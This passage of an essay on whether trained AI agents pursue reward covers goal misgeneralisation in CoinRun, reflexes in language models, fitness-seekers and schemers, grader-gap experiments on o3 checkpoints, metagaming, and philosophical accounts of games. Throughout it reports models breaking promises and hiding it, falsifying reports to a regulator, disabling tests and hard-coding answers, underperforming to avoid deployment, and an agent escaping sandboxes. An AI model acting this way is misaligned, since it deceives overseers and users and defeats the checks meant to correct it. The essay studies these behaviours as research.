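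Another objection is that reward may be the easiest aim to generalise. An agent trained only on litter might come to pursue litter, but one trained on thousands of unrelated tasks can't succeed by pursuing any single object. All its successful attempts have high reward in common, so a sufficiently capable agent might learn to pursue that. This makes reward-seeking more plausible in broadly trained agents but doesn't prove it, because the agent might instead learn a separate aim for each kind of task, or a general aim such as doing what the instructions ask.

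Other readers agreed with Turner's main point but thought he had exaggerated how many researchers were making the mistake. One reviewer withdrew a favourable assessment of the essay and later decided that doing so was probably an overreaction. The reviewer still thought it worth saying that it isn't true by definition that agents pursue reward, but regretted not making it clearer that they might turn out to pursue it anyway.

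It seems that the three steps are sound for the methods Turner had in mind, and that the bolder prediction has to be tested on actual agents. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner argues that cases of models exploiting their graders don't refute that prediction. Even if a model writes "To get higher reward, I should do X", that doesn't establish what primarily motivates it. It may value reward for its own sake, or it may treat a high score as a sign that it has done what the user wanted.

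### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a clear early example of an agent that learned something other than what its reward specified. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps, and in every level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

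The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent was still good at avoiding enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores a coin will sometimes hit it anyway because the coin is in its path, so a raw success rate can be misleading. In a later run in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's advantage of 3.63 percentage points could have come merely from being better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. Langosco and colleagues likewise compared their agents with one that acts as if the coin were invisible, and found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often.

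Running to the end earned the full 10 points in every one of the 100,000 training levels, so neither the agent's success in training nor its reward could show whether it was after the coin or going to the right. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn whichever aim is simpler or gives more frequent feedback, and going right seems to have been easier to learn than going to a coin.

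Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A rough calculation shows why that might be enough. If an agent that always runs right hits a randomly placed coin half the time, its average reward falls from 10 to

0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5 = 9.9

whereas an agent that goes after the coin can still earn 10. The gap is only 1%, but training can act on it, and previously there was no gap at all. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that spreading the coin over just the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

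Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but earns little reward, apparently because it is pursuing something else. Unlike specification gaming, this can happen even when the reward is exactly what the designers intended, as it was in CoinRun.

Their other experiments show the same ambiguity. One agent, trained to reach a yellow line in a maze, was given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line on the way, although its training had given it no reason to favour colour over shape. Another agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the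 last chest, although half of them were useless. Collecting keys had helped it open chests in training, and it kept collecting them when it already had enough.

It is less clear whether the CoinRun agent was pursuing the end of the level. When the researchers let it pass through the end wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, which counts against the idea that it was trying to reach the wall. It might have been trying to get as far right as possible, or it might have had a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles. Moving the coin can't distinguish between these, because going right still took the agent as far right as before.

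The agent's critic, which estimated how much reward to expect, assigned the highest value to being just short of the wall. In 950 images, the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to its estimates. On Pober's version of the reward theory, the critic is the best candidate for having a desire, and the desire would be for the wall, but the agent also ran straight past the wall.

Langosco and colleagues do offer a formal way of separating goals from mere routines. They compare how probable the agent's path is on two hypotheses:

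*p*(path | agent) > *p*(path | device)

The test compares two hypotheses about a policy. The agent hypothesis averages over the goals the policy might have, and the device hypothesis averages over simple rules it might follow. If the agent hypothesis fits the behaviour better and the reward is low, the case counts as goal misgeneralisation. On a small grid, a policy that walked to the goal's former location from any starting point had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. The probability was about 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a single route and wandered at random when it started elsewhere.

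The result depends heavily on which rules the devices can follow. In the grid, a device could see only what kind of square was in front of it, so it couldn't have found its way to a distant spot. A device that could see the whole screen could easily follow the rule "go right and jump over obstacles". The comparison is useful for showing that the agent was competent at something, but a sufficiently elaborate habit would also pass it.

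Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, describe a case that comes closer to testing whether an agent pursues reward. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert partner that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and collected negative reward, even though it could observe that reward. So the agent wasn't following its partner as a means to reward that it would drop when it stopped working.

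### Reflexes and flexible pursuit

In 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist drew a related distinction for language models. Training can instil *reflexes*, which persist even when the context shows that they are pointless. It can also produce *flexible pursuit* of reward, in which a model changes its behaviour as it learns more about what would earn a good score.

Developers let models run code in isolated environments called sandboxes. In one of nostalgebraist's invented examples, every sandbox in training has the same flaw, and exploiting it always helps with the task. A model might learn the exact command that worked. It would then start each session on a customer's computer with that command, even though the command refers to a folder that doesn't exist there. After the command failed, the model would try it again later. A model that had learned to look for ways out of sandboxes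 would read the error message and try something else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved like the second model, since they spent days adapting to what they believed about the scorer.

Nostalgebraist sees the stock phrases of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in 2026, as a real example of a trained habit. Many of the phrases probably appealed to another model that graded Fable's answers. If a user tells Fable that they annoy him, it will explain accurately why they don't work on him and then use them again. If it were trying to please him, or even to impress a grader who cared whether he was pleased, it should have stopped.

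Gopher, an older model, had a simpler habit. Shah and colleagues showed it ten worked examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. When they then gave it an expression with no unknowns, it still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?" It asked the right number of questions when there were one or three unknowns, so it had learned something more flexible than always asking two.

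According to nostalgebraist, reflexes develop when one fixed response satisfies the grader in nearly every case, because the model can then score well without learning anything subtler. Hard tasks, where the successful method varies, favour flexible pursuit of the outcome. This is plausible, though Bouton's experiments with rats show that how training is arranged can matter as much as the amount.

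There is no sharp line between a reflex and the pursuit of an outcome. Training a reflex in more varied conditions may tie it to more features of the situation, until it begins to look like a judgement about what will work. Gopher's questions were already partly like this. So it may be better to ask which changes a behaviour adjusts to than whether it is a reflex. nostalgebraist suggests that pursuing an outcome generally needs reasoning and a reflex doesn't. But a model can do some reasoning without writing it down, so experiments on its behaviour are more reliable than reading its written reasoning.

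People also disagree about which category matters more in practice. nostalgebraist thinks nearly all the annoying effects of training in everyday use are reflexes. Critics point to growing evidence that models adapt to what they think a grader wants. Both could be right, since a model could have reflexes in one setting and pursue reward in another.

### The general test

Suppose the coding agent always checks whether its date converter handles 29 February before it submits the program. The hidden tests in training often included that date, so the check raised its score. Checking is also good practice, and a user watching the agent would probably assume it wanted the program to work.

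Now the user tells the agent that the program will run once, on ten listed dates, and that she will then delete it. None of the dates is 29 February, and the check would take most of an hour that she needs for something else. An agent that wanted to give her a useful program would look at the ten dates and skip the check, whereas an agent with a reflex would do the check anyway, perhaps while agreeing that it served no purpose.

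An agent that wanted a high score might also continue if it thought the grader would still try 29 February. So the experimenter needs a second message saying that the grader will try only the ten listed dates. The score-seeking agent should then stop, while the agent with the reflex should continue.

The general test is to change what the behaviour would achieve, tell the agent, and see whether the behaviour changes. The agent must get no further training in between, for the same reason that Adams and Dickinson's rats got no pellets in the final stage. If the agent received a low score each time it did the check, it might stop because training had weakened the habit, and the test would not show whether it had been pursuing an outcome.

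The experimenter also needs a control message. For example, in some sessions the experimenter could tell the agent that the program will run every day on whatever dates customers enter. This message is about as long and distracting as the one that makes the check pointless, but it leaves the check useful. Suppose the agent does the check in 88% of the control sessions and in 35% of the sessions where it is pointless. The difference of 53 percentage points is the part of the checking rate that depends on what the check would achieve. If the rate were 88% in both, the check would look like a habit.

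However, it would only look like a habit. The agent might not have believed the message, like a rat that hasn't fully learned to dislike its food. It might have believed the message without seeing what followed from it, as the thirsty rats seem not to have known what sugar water would do for them. Or it might have been pursuing a third outcome that the message didn't affect. The experimenter can test for the first two possibilities by asking the agent what the program is for and seeing whether it uses the information elsewhere, for instance by leaving customer instructions out of the documentation. Testing for the third requires more messages, each removing a different possible benefit of the check.

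A change in behaviour is usually stronger evidence, but in a language model the change may itself be a trained habit. A rat has no prior training in what to do when pellets make it sick, whereas a model may have trained on thousands of requests that say a program is temporary and learned to skip checks in response to that phrase. The best protection is to use reasons the agent is unlikely to have met in training and to express them in several ways. An agent that responds sensibly to all of them is doing more than reacting to a phrase, and on the dispositional account it is hard to see what else wanting the outcome would require. OpenAI used a version of this test in July 2026, giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what a grader prefers.

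## Whether trained models seek reward

A reward-seeking model adjusts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards. Turner's argument left open whether training produces such models. Researchers have since argued about which motivations training favours. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, have tried to measure reward-seeking directly.

### How training selects motivations

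Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, proposed the behavioural selection model in December 2025. Its central idea is that a motivation gains influence when the behaviour it causes gets it selected, such as through reinforcement during training or the developers' choice of which version to release. A motivation is "fit" to the extent that the behaviour it causes gives it influence over what the released model does.

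In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen restates the model, which uses a causal graph to connect a motivation's present actions to its later influence. In simplified form, the graph is a single chain:

action → reward → reinforcement → influence in deployment → later consequences

"Deployment" means using the model for real work. An agent could want something at any point on this chain. Mallen describes three families of motivation, not meant as a complete list, that would each produce roughly the fittest possible behaviour.

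| Family | What it wants | A coding agent of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| **Fitness-seeker** | Influence in deployment, or something shortly before it on the chain, such as reward | Passes the tests because it wants a high score |
| **Schemer** | Something that influence in deployment would lead to | Passes the tests so that developers release it unchanged and it can later pursue a project of its own |
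| **Kludge** | Several things further back on the chain, none of which is selection | Likes tidy code, likes to see tests pass and habitually checks 29 February, a mixture that happens to score as well as possible |

Since all three score about equally well, the scores can't determine which one training produces. Mallen thinks that depends on other properties of the motivations, such as simplicity. A fitness-seeker and a schemer each have one goal that applies to every task, so training on any task could strengthen it. But a schemer must also work out that high scores serve its long-term goal, and be ready to stop seeking them when they no longer do. That readiness makes no difference during training, so Mallen suggests that it might fade and leave an agent that wants high scores for their own sake. This is a conjecture about how networks learn, and the extra reasoning might take so little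 computation that training never removes it.

The table omits the motivation that developers intend because it loses reward whenever the grader makes a mistake. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects what the user wanted on one task in twenty. An agent that always does what the user wants earns 0.95 on average, while an agent that always does what the grader will accept earns 1. Under the toy update, this gap of 0.05 would raise the probability of score-seeking from 1% to 50% in about 92 rounds (ln 99 ÷ 0.05). With a perfect grader, both agents would earn the same reward, so the intended motivation would still have no advantage.

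This argument depends on the score-seeker judging the grader accurately. If it misjudged the grader on more than one task in twenty, the agent that just served the user would score higher. Selection also can't strengthen a motivation that never arises. Mallen accepts that fitness-seeking is far from certain, and says that some training methods can make the intended motivation nearly as fit as rival motivations.

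### Other things a fitness-seeker might want

People who worry about reward-seeking usually imagine an agent that wants a high score on its current task. Mallen argues that the same reasoning makes several neighbouring motivations just as plausible. One of them is wanting each action to have a high return. In basic policy gradient training, an action gains strength in proportion to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it:

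*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γrₜ*₊₁ + *γ*²*rₜ*₊₂ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and *γ* is the discount for each step of delay. If a coding agent writes a plan and then a program, and gets one undiscounted reward at the end, both actions have the same return. An agent that pursues return on each action then behaves the same way as one that pursues reward on the whole task. They behave differently if a reviewer scores the plan separately and training passes no credit back to it from the program. An agent that pursued return action by action would write whatever plan the reviewer would score highest, even if that made the program worse. Mallen thinks such an agent might be safer, because it would be nearly impossible to seize power with a single action.

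An influence-seeker wants to keep its influence over the model's behaviour and would give up reward to do so. It should behave differently from a reward-seeker in what Mallen calls an honest test. Developers give a model real control over its own training inside an isolated computer system, truthfully tell it so, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker should do this even if it expects the developers to retrain it in response, whereas an influence-seeker should behave well so that the developers keep it.

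However, a model has little reason to believe that the test is honest, and developers can make this worse. If they train against every model that takes the reward, they may end up with a reward-seeker that no longer trusts such offers, or with an influence-seeker. Good behaviour in an honest test is therefore much weaker evidence after such training.

Mallen doesn't count simple learned tricks, such as the toy agent's lookup tables, as fitness-seeking. A more capable agent might qualify if it used a lookup table only when it believed the table would score well.

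### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

A simpler test would have been to tell each model what the grader wanted, and some models do respond to such information. In one trial, a user asked a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a copy saved partway through training) for a random odd number, and a stray block of data indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. But GPT-5.5, a later model, treated a stated conflict between the grader and users as a test, and wrote its code in the users' preferred style. A model that does this may be serving users, or it may be doing what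 it thinks an evaluator wants.

The researchers therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents written as if some claim were true. They described a world in which the claim was true, then had a language model extract individual facts from the description and turn them into about 4,600 news articles, memos, papers and other documents. They then trained the model they were testing to predict the documents' text. The documents described what people or graders preferred but not how AI models behaved, because the model might otherwise just copy the behaviour described.

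In one of these worlds, OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher marks to list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer explicit loops. A second copy of the model learns that these preferences are reversed. The researchers also used two other choices of style that, like this one, have no right answer: single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program stop.

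Each copy has to learn two conflicting preferences because one proved too ambiguous. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learned only that the grader liked comprehensions might write them because it assumed that users liked them too. If it also learns from the documents that users want loops, it can't satisfy both the grader and the users.

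As in the experiment with spoiled food, the models get the new information separately from the task. They learn about the grader from documents, and nobody rewards or penalises the code they write afterwards.

### The grader gap

Let *f* be a feature such as list comprehensions, and let *R* be the share of a model's programs that have it. Højmark and colleagues subtract one copy's rate from the other's:

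grader gap = *R*(grader prefers *f*, other party prefers not-*f*) − *R*(grader prefers not-*f*, other party prefers *f*)

Suppose the copy that believes the grader likes comprehensions uses them in 93% of its programs, and the copy with the opposite beliefs uses them in 7%. The gap is 93 − 7 = 86 percentage points in the grader's favour. If both copies use comprehensions 60% of the time, the gap is 0, even though the model has a clear preference for comprehensions. If the rates are 10% and 80%, the gap is −70 points, which means the model tends to follow the other party's preference over the grader's.

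A gap of zero can mean that the model gives no weight to either party's preference, that it gives equal weight to both, or that the documents had no effect.

Percentage points are awkward for rare or nearly universal features, because a rate close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. The researchers therefore also compare log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that a feature appears divided by the chance that it doesn't. In log-odds, the invented gap of 86 points is

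ln(93/7) − ln(7/93) ≈ 5.17

A 4-point rise adds 0.16 to the log-odds if it is from 48% to 52%, but 1.65 if it is from 1% to 5%. To avoid infinite log-odds, the researchers add one program with the feature and one without it to the counts before calculating each rate.

### The rise during o3's training

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that was part of o3's training. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities, and the checkpoints had received no safety training. The four parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The law served as a control because a model has little reason to care about it when writing code. Each checkpoint needed 36 trained copies, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features and two directions.

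Across 14 coding evaluations, the average log-odds gap in the grader's favour rose between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, the leadership or EU law. The researchers' estimated probability of a real increase rounded to 1.000 in each comparison. Gaps within pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little.

Højmark and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that training specifically increased sensitivity to the grader. The contrast could also arise if the early checkpoint already leaned slightly towards the grader and training only helped the model absorb the documents better. That could widen the gaps that included the grader, while a model that cared equally about users and the leadership would still show no gap between those two. The researchers investigated this explanation and several others, including longer reasoning,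 and found that none adequately explained the rise.

The rise was large on short Python problems and on a task that involved breaking a promise, but smaller and less certain on moral dilemmas and multi-step programming exercises. The researchers don't know why. The models may have sought reward less on those tasks, or they may have recalled the documents less often.

### Promises and false reports

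The researchers repeated the experiment with honesty in place of quotation marks, because using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each then had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

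| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts. In a transcript the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership considered a broken commitment a failure even if the task succeeded. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests and fail an unfinished program. It made the promise, used the tool anyway and didn't admit it.

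The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewarded completion. Most of the change came from the documents that described the grader as rewarding honesty. We would expect this from a model that had already assumed graders reward completion. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its starting point, perhaps because both made honesty more prominent.

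The pattern was similar in a test where a model could avoid penalties by falsifying reports to a regulator. The early checkpoint's behaviour depended only slightly on its beliefs about the grader, while the late checkpoint's depended on them heavily. On the dispositional account, the late checkpoint's behaviour is good evidence that it wanted the grader's approval, at least in these tests. It is also evidence that the model wasn't simply indifferent to honesty or attached to breaking promises, since changing one belief was enough to make it keep most of its promises.

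### Checks on models with known aims

The method is useful only if it can identify whose preferences a model follows. The researchers therefore trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. For each version, they told the model to act for that party in situations where the parties disagreed, and kept the attempts in which it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning as though it wanted to please that party for its own sake, and trained it on the results.

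On short Python problems, each of the three versions favoured the party it was trained to please. When the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions, for example, the version trained to please the grader showed a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour. But on three other evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, although training had moved it towards users. Højmark and colleagues note that the original model already favoured the grader and that this version had learned its new aim least thoroughly. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that the sign of a single gap doesn't reliably show whom a model is trying to please. Changes between versions are better evidence, because the tests use the same documents for each version.

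Researchers at Redwood Research provided a more independent check. They had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks with reinforcement learning, and both models had learned to cheat by editing the test files. The table gives the average gap for comprehensions on short Python problems, across the three parties contrasted with the grader in the documents.

| Model | Before training that led to cheating | After |
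|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood's researchers also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become more strongly reward-seeking than Kimi K2.5. The documents didn't mention editing tests, and a model that had learned only to edit tests would have no reason to change how it built lists, so the models seem to have learned something broader about satisfying graders. The result for Kimi K2.5 is weaker, though, because its gaps were small or negative on the task with the broken promise.

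### What the gap leaves open

The grader gap doesn't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or only as a means, for example to avoid modification and so keep some other goal. An experimenter could test this by changing what approval leads to. If documents convinced a model that its score would be deleted and never affect its training, the model should stop seeking approval if it had sought it only for protection, but not if it had sought it for its own sake.

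Recent work bears on whether models think that far ahead. Apollo Research's web page for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) lists an October 2026 paper titled *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. The forum post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* mentions evidence that models sometimes take later checkpoints into account when they act. Some models describe those checkpoints as future versions of themselves. A model would need to reason this way to seek approval for protection, but the same reasoning could serve many other goals.

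The experiment does bear on Turner's suggestion that a model might treat a high score as a sign that it has helped the user. Mallen describes an extreme case, an assistant that came to believe during training that users want whatever earns reward. If this assistant learns that users want the opposite of what the grader rewards, it should do what users want instead. A model that believes what it is told about both users and the grader, and still follows the grader, isn't just using the score as evidence of what users want.

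But it may be hard to show that a model believes both claims. Højmark and colleagues cite Slocum and colleagues, who found that implanted claims affect indirectly related tasks, hold up under hostile questioning and have internal representations close to those of real facts. In early trials by Højmark and colleagues, however, models could answer questions about the new claims but often failed to use them when writing code. Recall was still low on some tasks even after the researchers changed the training to make the claims more prominent. A small gap might therefore mean only that the model didn't recall the documents. The training might also have changed the models in other ways, and the researchers didn't compare them with the originals across a wide range of prompts.

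The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks. It also doesn't cover the released version of o3, which had gone through safety training.

### Reasoning about graders

Models also write about graders when nobody has brought them up. In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya reported on OpenAI's alignment blog that this became more common during o3's capabilities training. They called it metagaming, after the practice in tabletop games of using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model metagames if it reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario its task describes, such as whether hidden tests will run after it submits its program.

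Metagaming increased both in tests of alignment and in difficult engineering tasks. Remarks that a task looked like a test of alignment rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in the alignment tests but stayed at zero in the engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the increase in metagaming, because in the test with falsified reports it rose steadily while the length of the reasoning barely changed.

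Incentives also mattered. In one test, a model learned that scoring above a certain threshold would prevent its deployment, so it had a reason to answer badly on purpose. During training, its reasoning referred increasingly often to being in an evaluation. These references did not increase in a variant where scoring *below* the threshold would prevent deployment.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the July experiment, points out that a model might work out what the grader rewards and then do something else. In one of the March tests, a model had to give a safety board a copy of its private survey answers. It reasoned about oversight more as training went on, but its rate of misbehavior ended close to where it began.

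Later alignment training had mixed effects. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% on an impossible coding task. On the test that gave the model a reason to answer badly, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. On the test with falsified reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI's researchers couldn't tell whether that last drop meant the model had better motives or had merely stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

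Some evidence suggests that models think about graders without writing it down. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Written remarks about a grader can't establish this kind of causal effect by themselves.

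nostalgebraist objects that the definition of metagaming depends on what the person who wrote the task had in mind. One person sets a programming problem and thinks of the grading as a separate matter. Another sets the same problem and expects the model to consider how someone will judge the result. The model sees the same words in both cases, but its thoughts about grading count as metagaming only in the first. Schoen agreed that the concept was loose and could be improved, and said that the aim had been to describe how the model's reasoning changed during training. The objection applies less to the grader gap, which doesn't require anyone to decide where a task's story ends.

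### Only when a task looks graded?

nostalgebraist accepts that models can adapt to what they believe about a grader, but thinks they do so mainly when a task looks like a graded exercise, with a self-contained problem and a result that someone could score. GPT-5.6 Sol is the main example. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. But nostalgebraist used Sol almost every day for programming and didn't notice it cheating at all. People can behave in a similar way. Someone who studied the examiner's habits at school may later do a job without looking for a hidden marking scheme.

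Some of this experience is weak evidence, because much of nostalgebraist's work with Sol is discussing software design, which offers little opportunity to cheat. A comparison with some Claude models is more informative. When nostalgebraist gave them a score to increase, they pursued it single-mindedly and found solutions that satisfied the scoring rule but weren't what nostalgebraist wanted. When they saw the same rule only as a description of what would be good, they used better judgement. nostalgebraist presents this as an anecdote and hasn't tested it systematically.

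Schoen replied that nostalgebraist was giving too much weight to personal experience. Other users report that models cheat fairly regularly in ordinary coding, and Schoen thought that evidence from several models increasingly favoured the view that models adapt to graders. Schoen found it reasonable to make the more modest claim that how mechanically models seek reward probably depends on the context, but thought that nostalgebraist's essay gave the impression of a much stronger claim. nostalgebraist answered that the essay's main argument was compatible with models cheating frequently in some people's work. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how common the contexts are in which models seek reward.

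Other readers explained nostalgebraist's experience differently. One thought the important difference was between short, frequently checked sessions and long, unsupervised runs. This reader had left a model working until several hundred tests passed, and later found that it had disabled 15 tests and hard-coded the answers for 10 more. Graded exercises in training are often long and unsupervised too, so ordinary experience rarely separates the two explanations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working for long periods on graded tasks, so their behavior fits both explanations.

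Another reader suggested that much of the models' helpful behaviour also comes from reinforcement learning, with more complex graders and realistic requests. If a grader rewards a mixture of things that users care about, the easiest way to get a high score may be to help the user. A model that works well in ordinary use may then still be seeking reward, so the absence of cheating would not show that it has stopped doing so.

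The July experiment doesn't settle the matter, because Højmark and colleagues say a model may seek reward on some kinds of task and not on others, and they limit their conclusions to the kinds they tested, all of which were evaluations. Rates of metagaming are low in ordinary use. OpenAI's researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with Codex, the company's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. Anthropic also found that Fable's representations of graders were less active in deployment than in the relevant training tasks. These findings favour nostalgebraist's view, although OpenAI's figures count only what the models wrote.

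Mallen's work for Redwood Research suggests why a reward-seeker might behave differently in training and in deployment. Some of these models would always act as if they were in training, however strong the evidence that they weren't. Others would seek reward only in proportion to how likely they thought it was that they were in training, so their other motives would have more influence in deployment. A model that always assumes it is in training avoids the mistake of seeking reward less while it is still being trained. But this advantage is small if models in training are never as confident that they are deployed as they will be once they actually are.

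The grader gap could help decide between these views. Researchers could give the two copies the same coding tasks with and without a visible score, in both short supervised sessions and long unsupervised ones. A gap of 60 points with a score and 10 without one, regardless of session length, would support nostalgebraist's explanation. A gap of 60 points in long sessions and 10 in short ones, with or without a score, would suggest that supervision matters more. A gap of 60 points in all four conditions would suggest that the model was seeking reward throughout, even when it seemed only to be helping.

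## Outcomes that include the way they are reached

If a user asks for a date converter and the program gets her dates right, she has what she wanted, however the agent wrote it. Other outcomes depend on how someone reaches them. A man who drops a golf ball into the hole by hand hasn't won at golf, and a man who pays someone to have dinner with him hasn't made a friend. If an outcome includes a disposition, an agent without that disposition can't reach the outcome by trickery or luck.

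### Crossing the line first

Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, imagines asking a long-distance runner why he entered a race. The runner could truthfully say that he wants to take part, to win, or to cross the finish line ahead of the others. These are different goals. For example, a runner who cuts across the infield may cross the line first without winning.

Suits calls crossing the line first the *pre-lusory* goal (from *ludus*, Latin for game) because one can describe it without mentioning a game. Getting a golf ball into a hole is another example. Winning is the *lusory* goal, and it makes sense only in terms of the game's rules, which forbid the most efficient ways of reaching the pre-lusory goal. For example, shooting a boxer is the surest way to keep him down for a count of ten, but it would not win the match.

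According to Suits, someone playing a game tries to bring about some state of affairs using only the means the rules permit. The rules exclude more efficient means, and the player accepts the rules just because they make the activity possible. Suits calls this acceptance the lusory attitude. A player who ignores good advice, such as keeping an eye on the ball, plays badly, but one who breaks a rule that makes up the game isn't playing it at all. Suits makes an exception for rules with a fixed penalty. A hockey player can foul on purpose, accept the penalty and still win, because the game provides for this.

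On this account, the language models that altered the board when told to win at chess did not win, and at most obtained a record of a win. The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes a similar case from Suits's book *The Grasshopper* (1978). Suits says that a player who cheats to get the pot has changed his goal from winning a game to gaining money. The models' goal need not have changed, since they may have been pursuing only the recorded result from the start.

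*Rethinking the notion of prelusory goal* argues that Suits misdescribes what people aim at before they play a sport, and that they simply want a sporting event to take part in. Even if that is right, crossing the line first is different from winning.

Winning a single game requires less of a player's character than Suits's definition suggests. A chess player might intend to cheat if she falls behind, but never fall behind and win with legal moves. Most people would say that she won, even though she was disposed to cheat throughout. Suits might deny it, because she never fully accepted the rules. But everyone agrees that AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and nothing suggests that it accepted the rules of Go in the way Suits describes. It seems safer to say that winning a game requires keeping to the rules during that game.

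A chess player who cheats when she is behind does not win those games, even if the record books list them as wins. To win reliably against a wide range of opponents, including strong ones, and in games where cheating would be easy, she needs a standing disposition to keep to the rules as well as skill at chess.

### Chess for sweets

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no interest in the game but badly wants sweets. He offers the child 50 cents' worth of sweets for each weekly game and another 50 cents' worth for winning, which he makes difficult but possible. MacIntyre says that as long as sweets are the child's only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if cheating will work.

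Suppose the child wins one fair game in five. Playing fairly then earns an average of 50 + 0.2 × 50 = 60 cents' worth of sweets a week, while undetected cheating earns 100. If the adult catches a share *d* of the cheating and gives no sweets in those weeks, cheating earns an average of 100 × (1 − *d*), which falls to 60 when *d* is 40%. Above that rate, fair play earns more, but the child would be playing fairly to get more sweets, which was also the reason to cheat.

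MacIntyre hopes the child will come to value things that only chess or a similar game can offer, such as particular kinds of analytical skill and strategic imagination. He calls these *internal goods*. People can specify them only by referring to games like chess, and recognise them only by playing. Sweets, money and prestige are *external goods*, which people can always get in some other way. According to MacIntyre, a child who wants the internal goods and cheats defeats only himself or herself, and no longer the adult.

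Internal goods can include a way of life as well as skills. *Missing the point?* (2026), a University of Edinburgh blog post, describes MacIntyre's example of portrait painting, whose internal goods include excellent portraits and living a painter's life. A forger might sell a copied portrait for as much as the original, but the sale wouldn't give him a painter's life.

MacIntyre first defines virtues as acquired human qualities that enable people to achieve the goods internal to practices, according to *Alasdair MacIntyre*, an introduction to his thought. A practice, such as chess or painting, is roughly a complex, established and cooperative activity that has such goods.

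A chess player who copied every move from a computer would never develop strategic imagination, so a player needs some disposition to work out moves for herself. But a strong player who cheats in one tournament doesn't lose her skill, and someone who never cheats at chess may cheat on his taxes. By itself, the chess example supports only the claim that a player needs a disposition to play properly most of the time, which is much narrower than honesty.

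The example also shows that the right motive can come later. The child has to play chess before finding anything in it to value, so at first the child must be able to develop the skill while playing for sweets. In Aristotle's account, virtue is more demanding because it also depends on why a person acts.

### What a friend would have done

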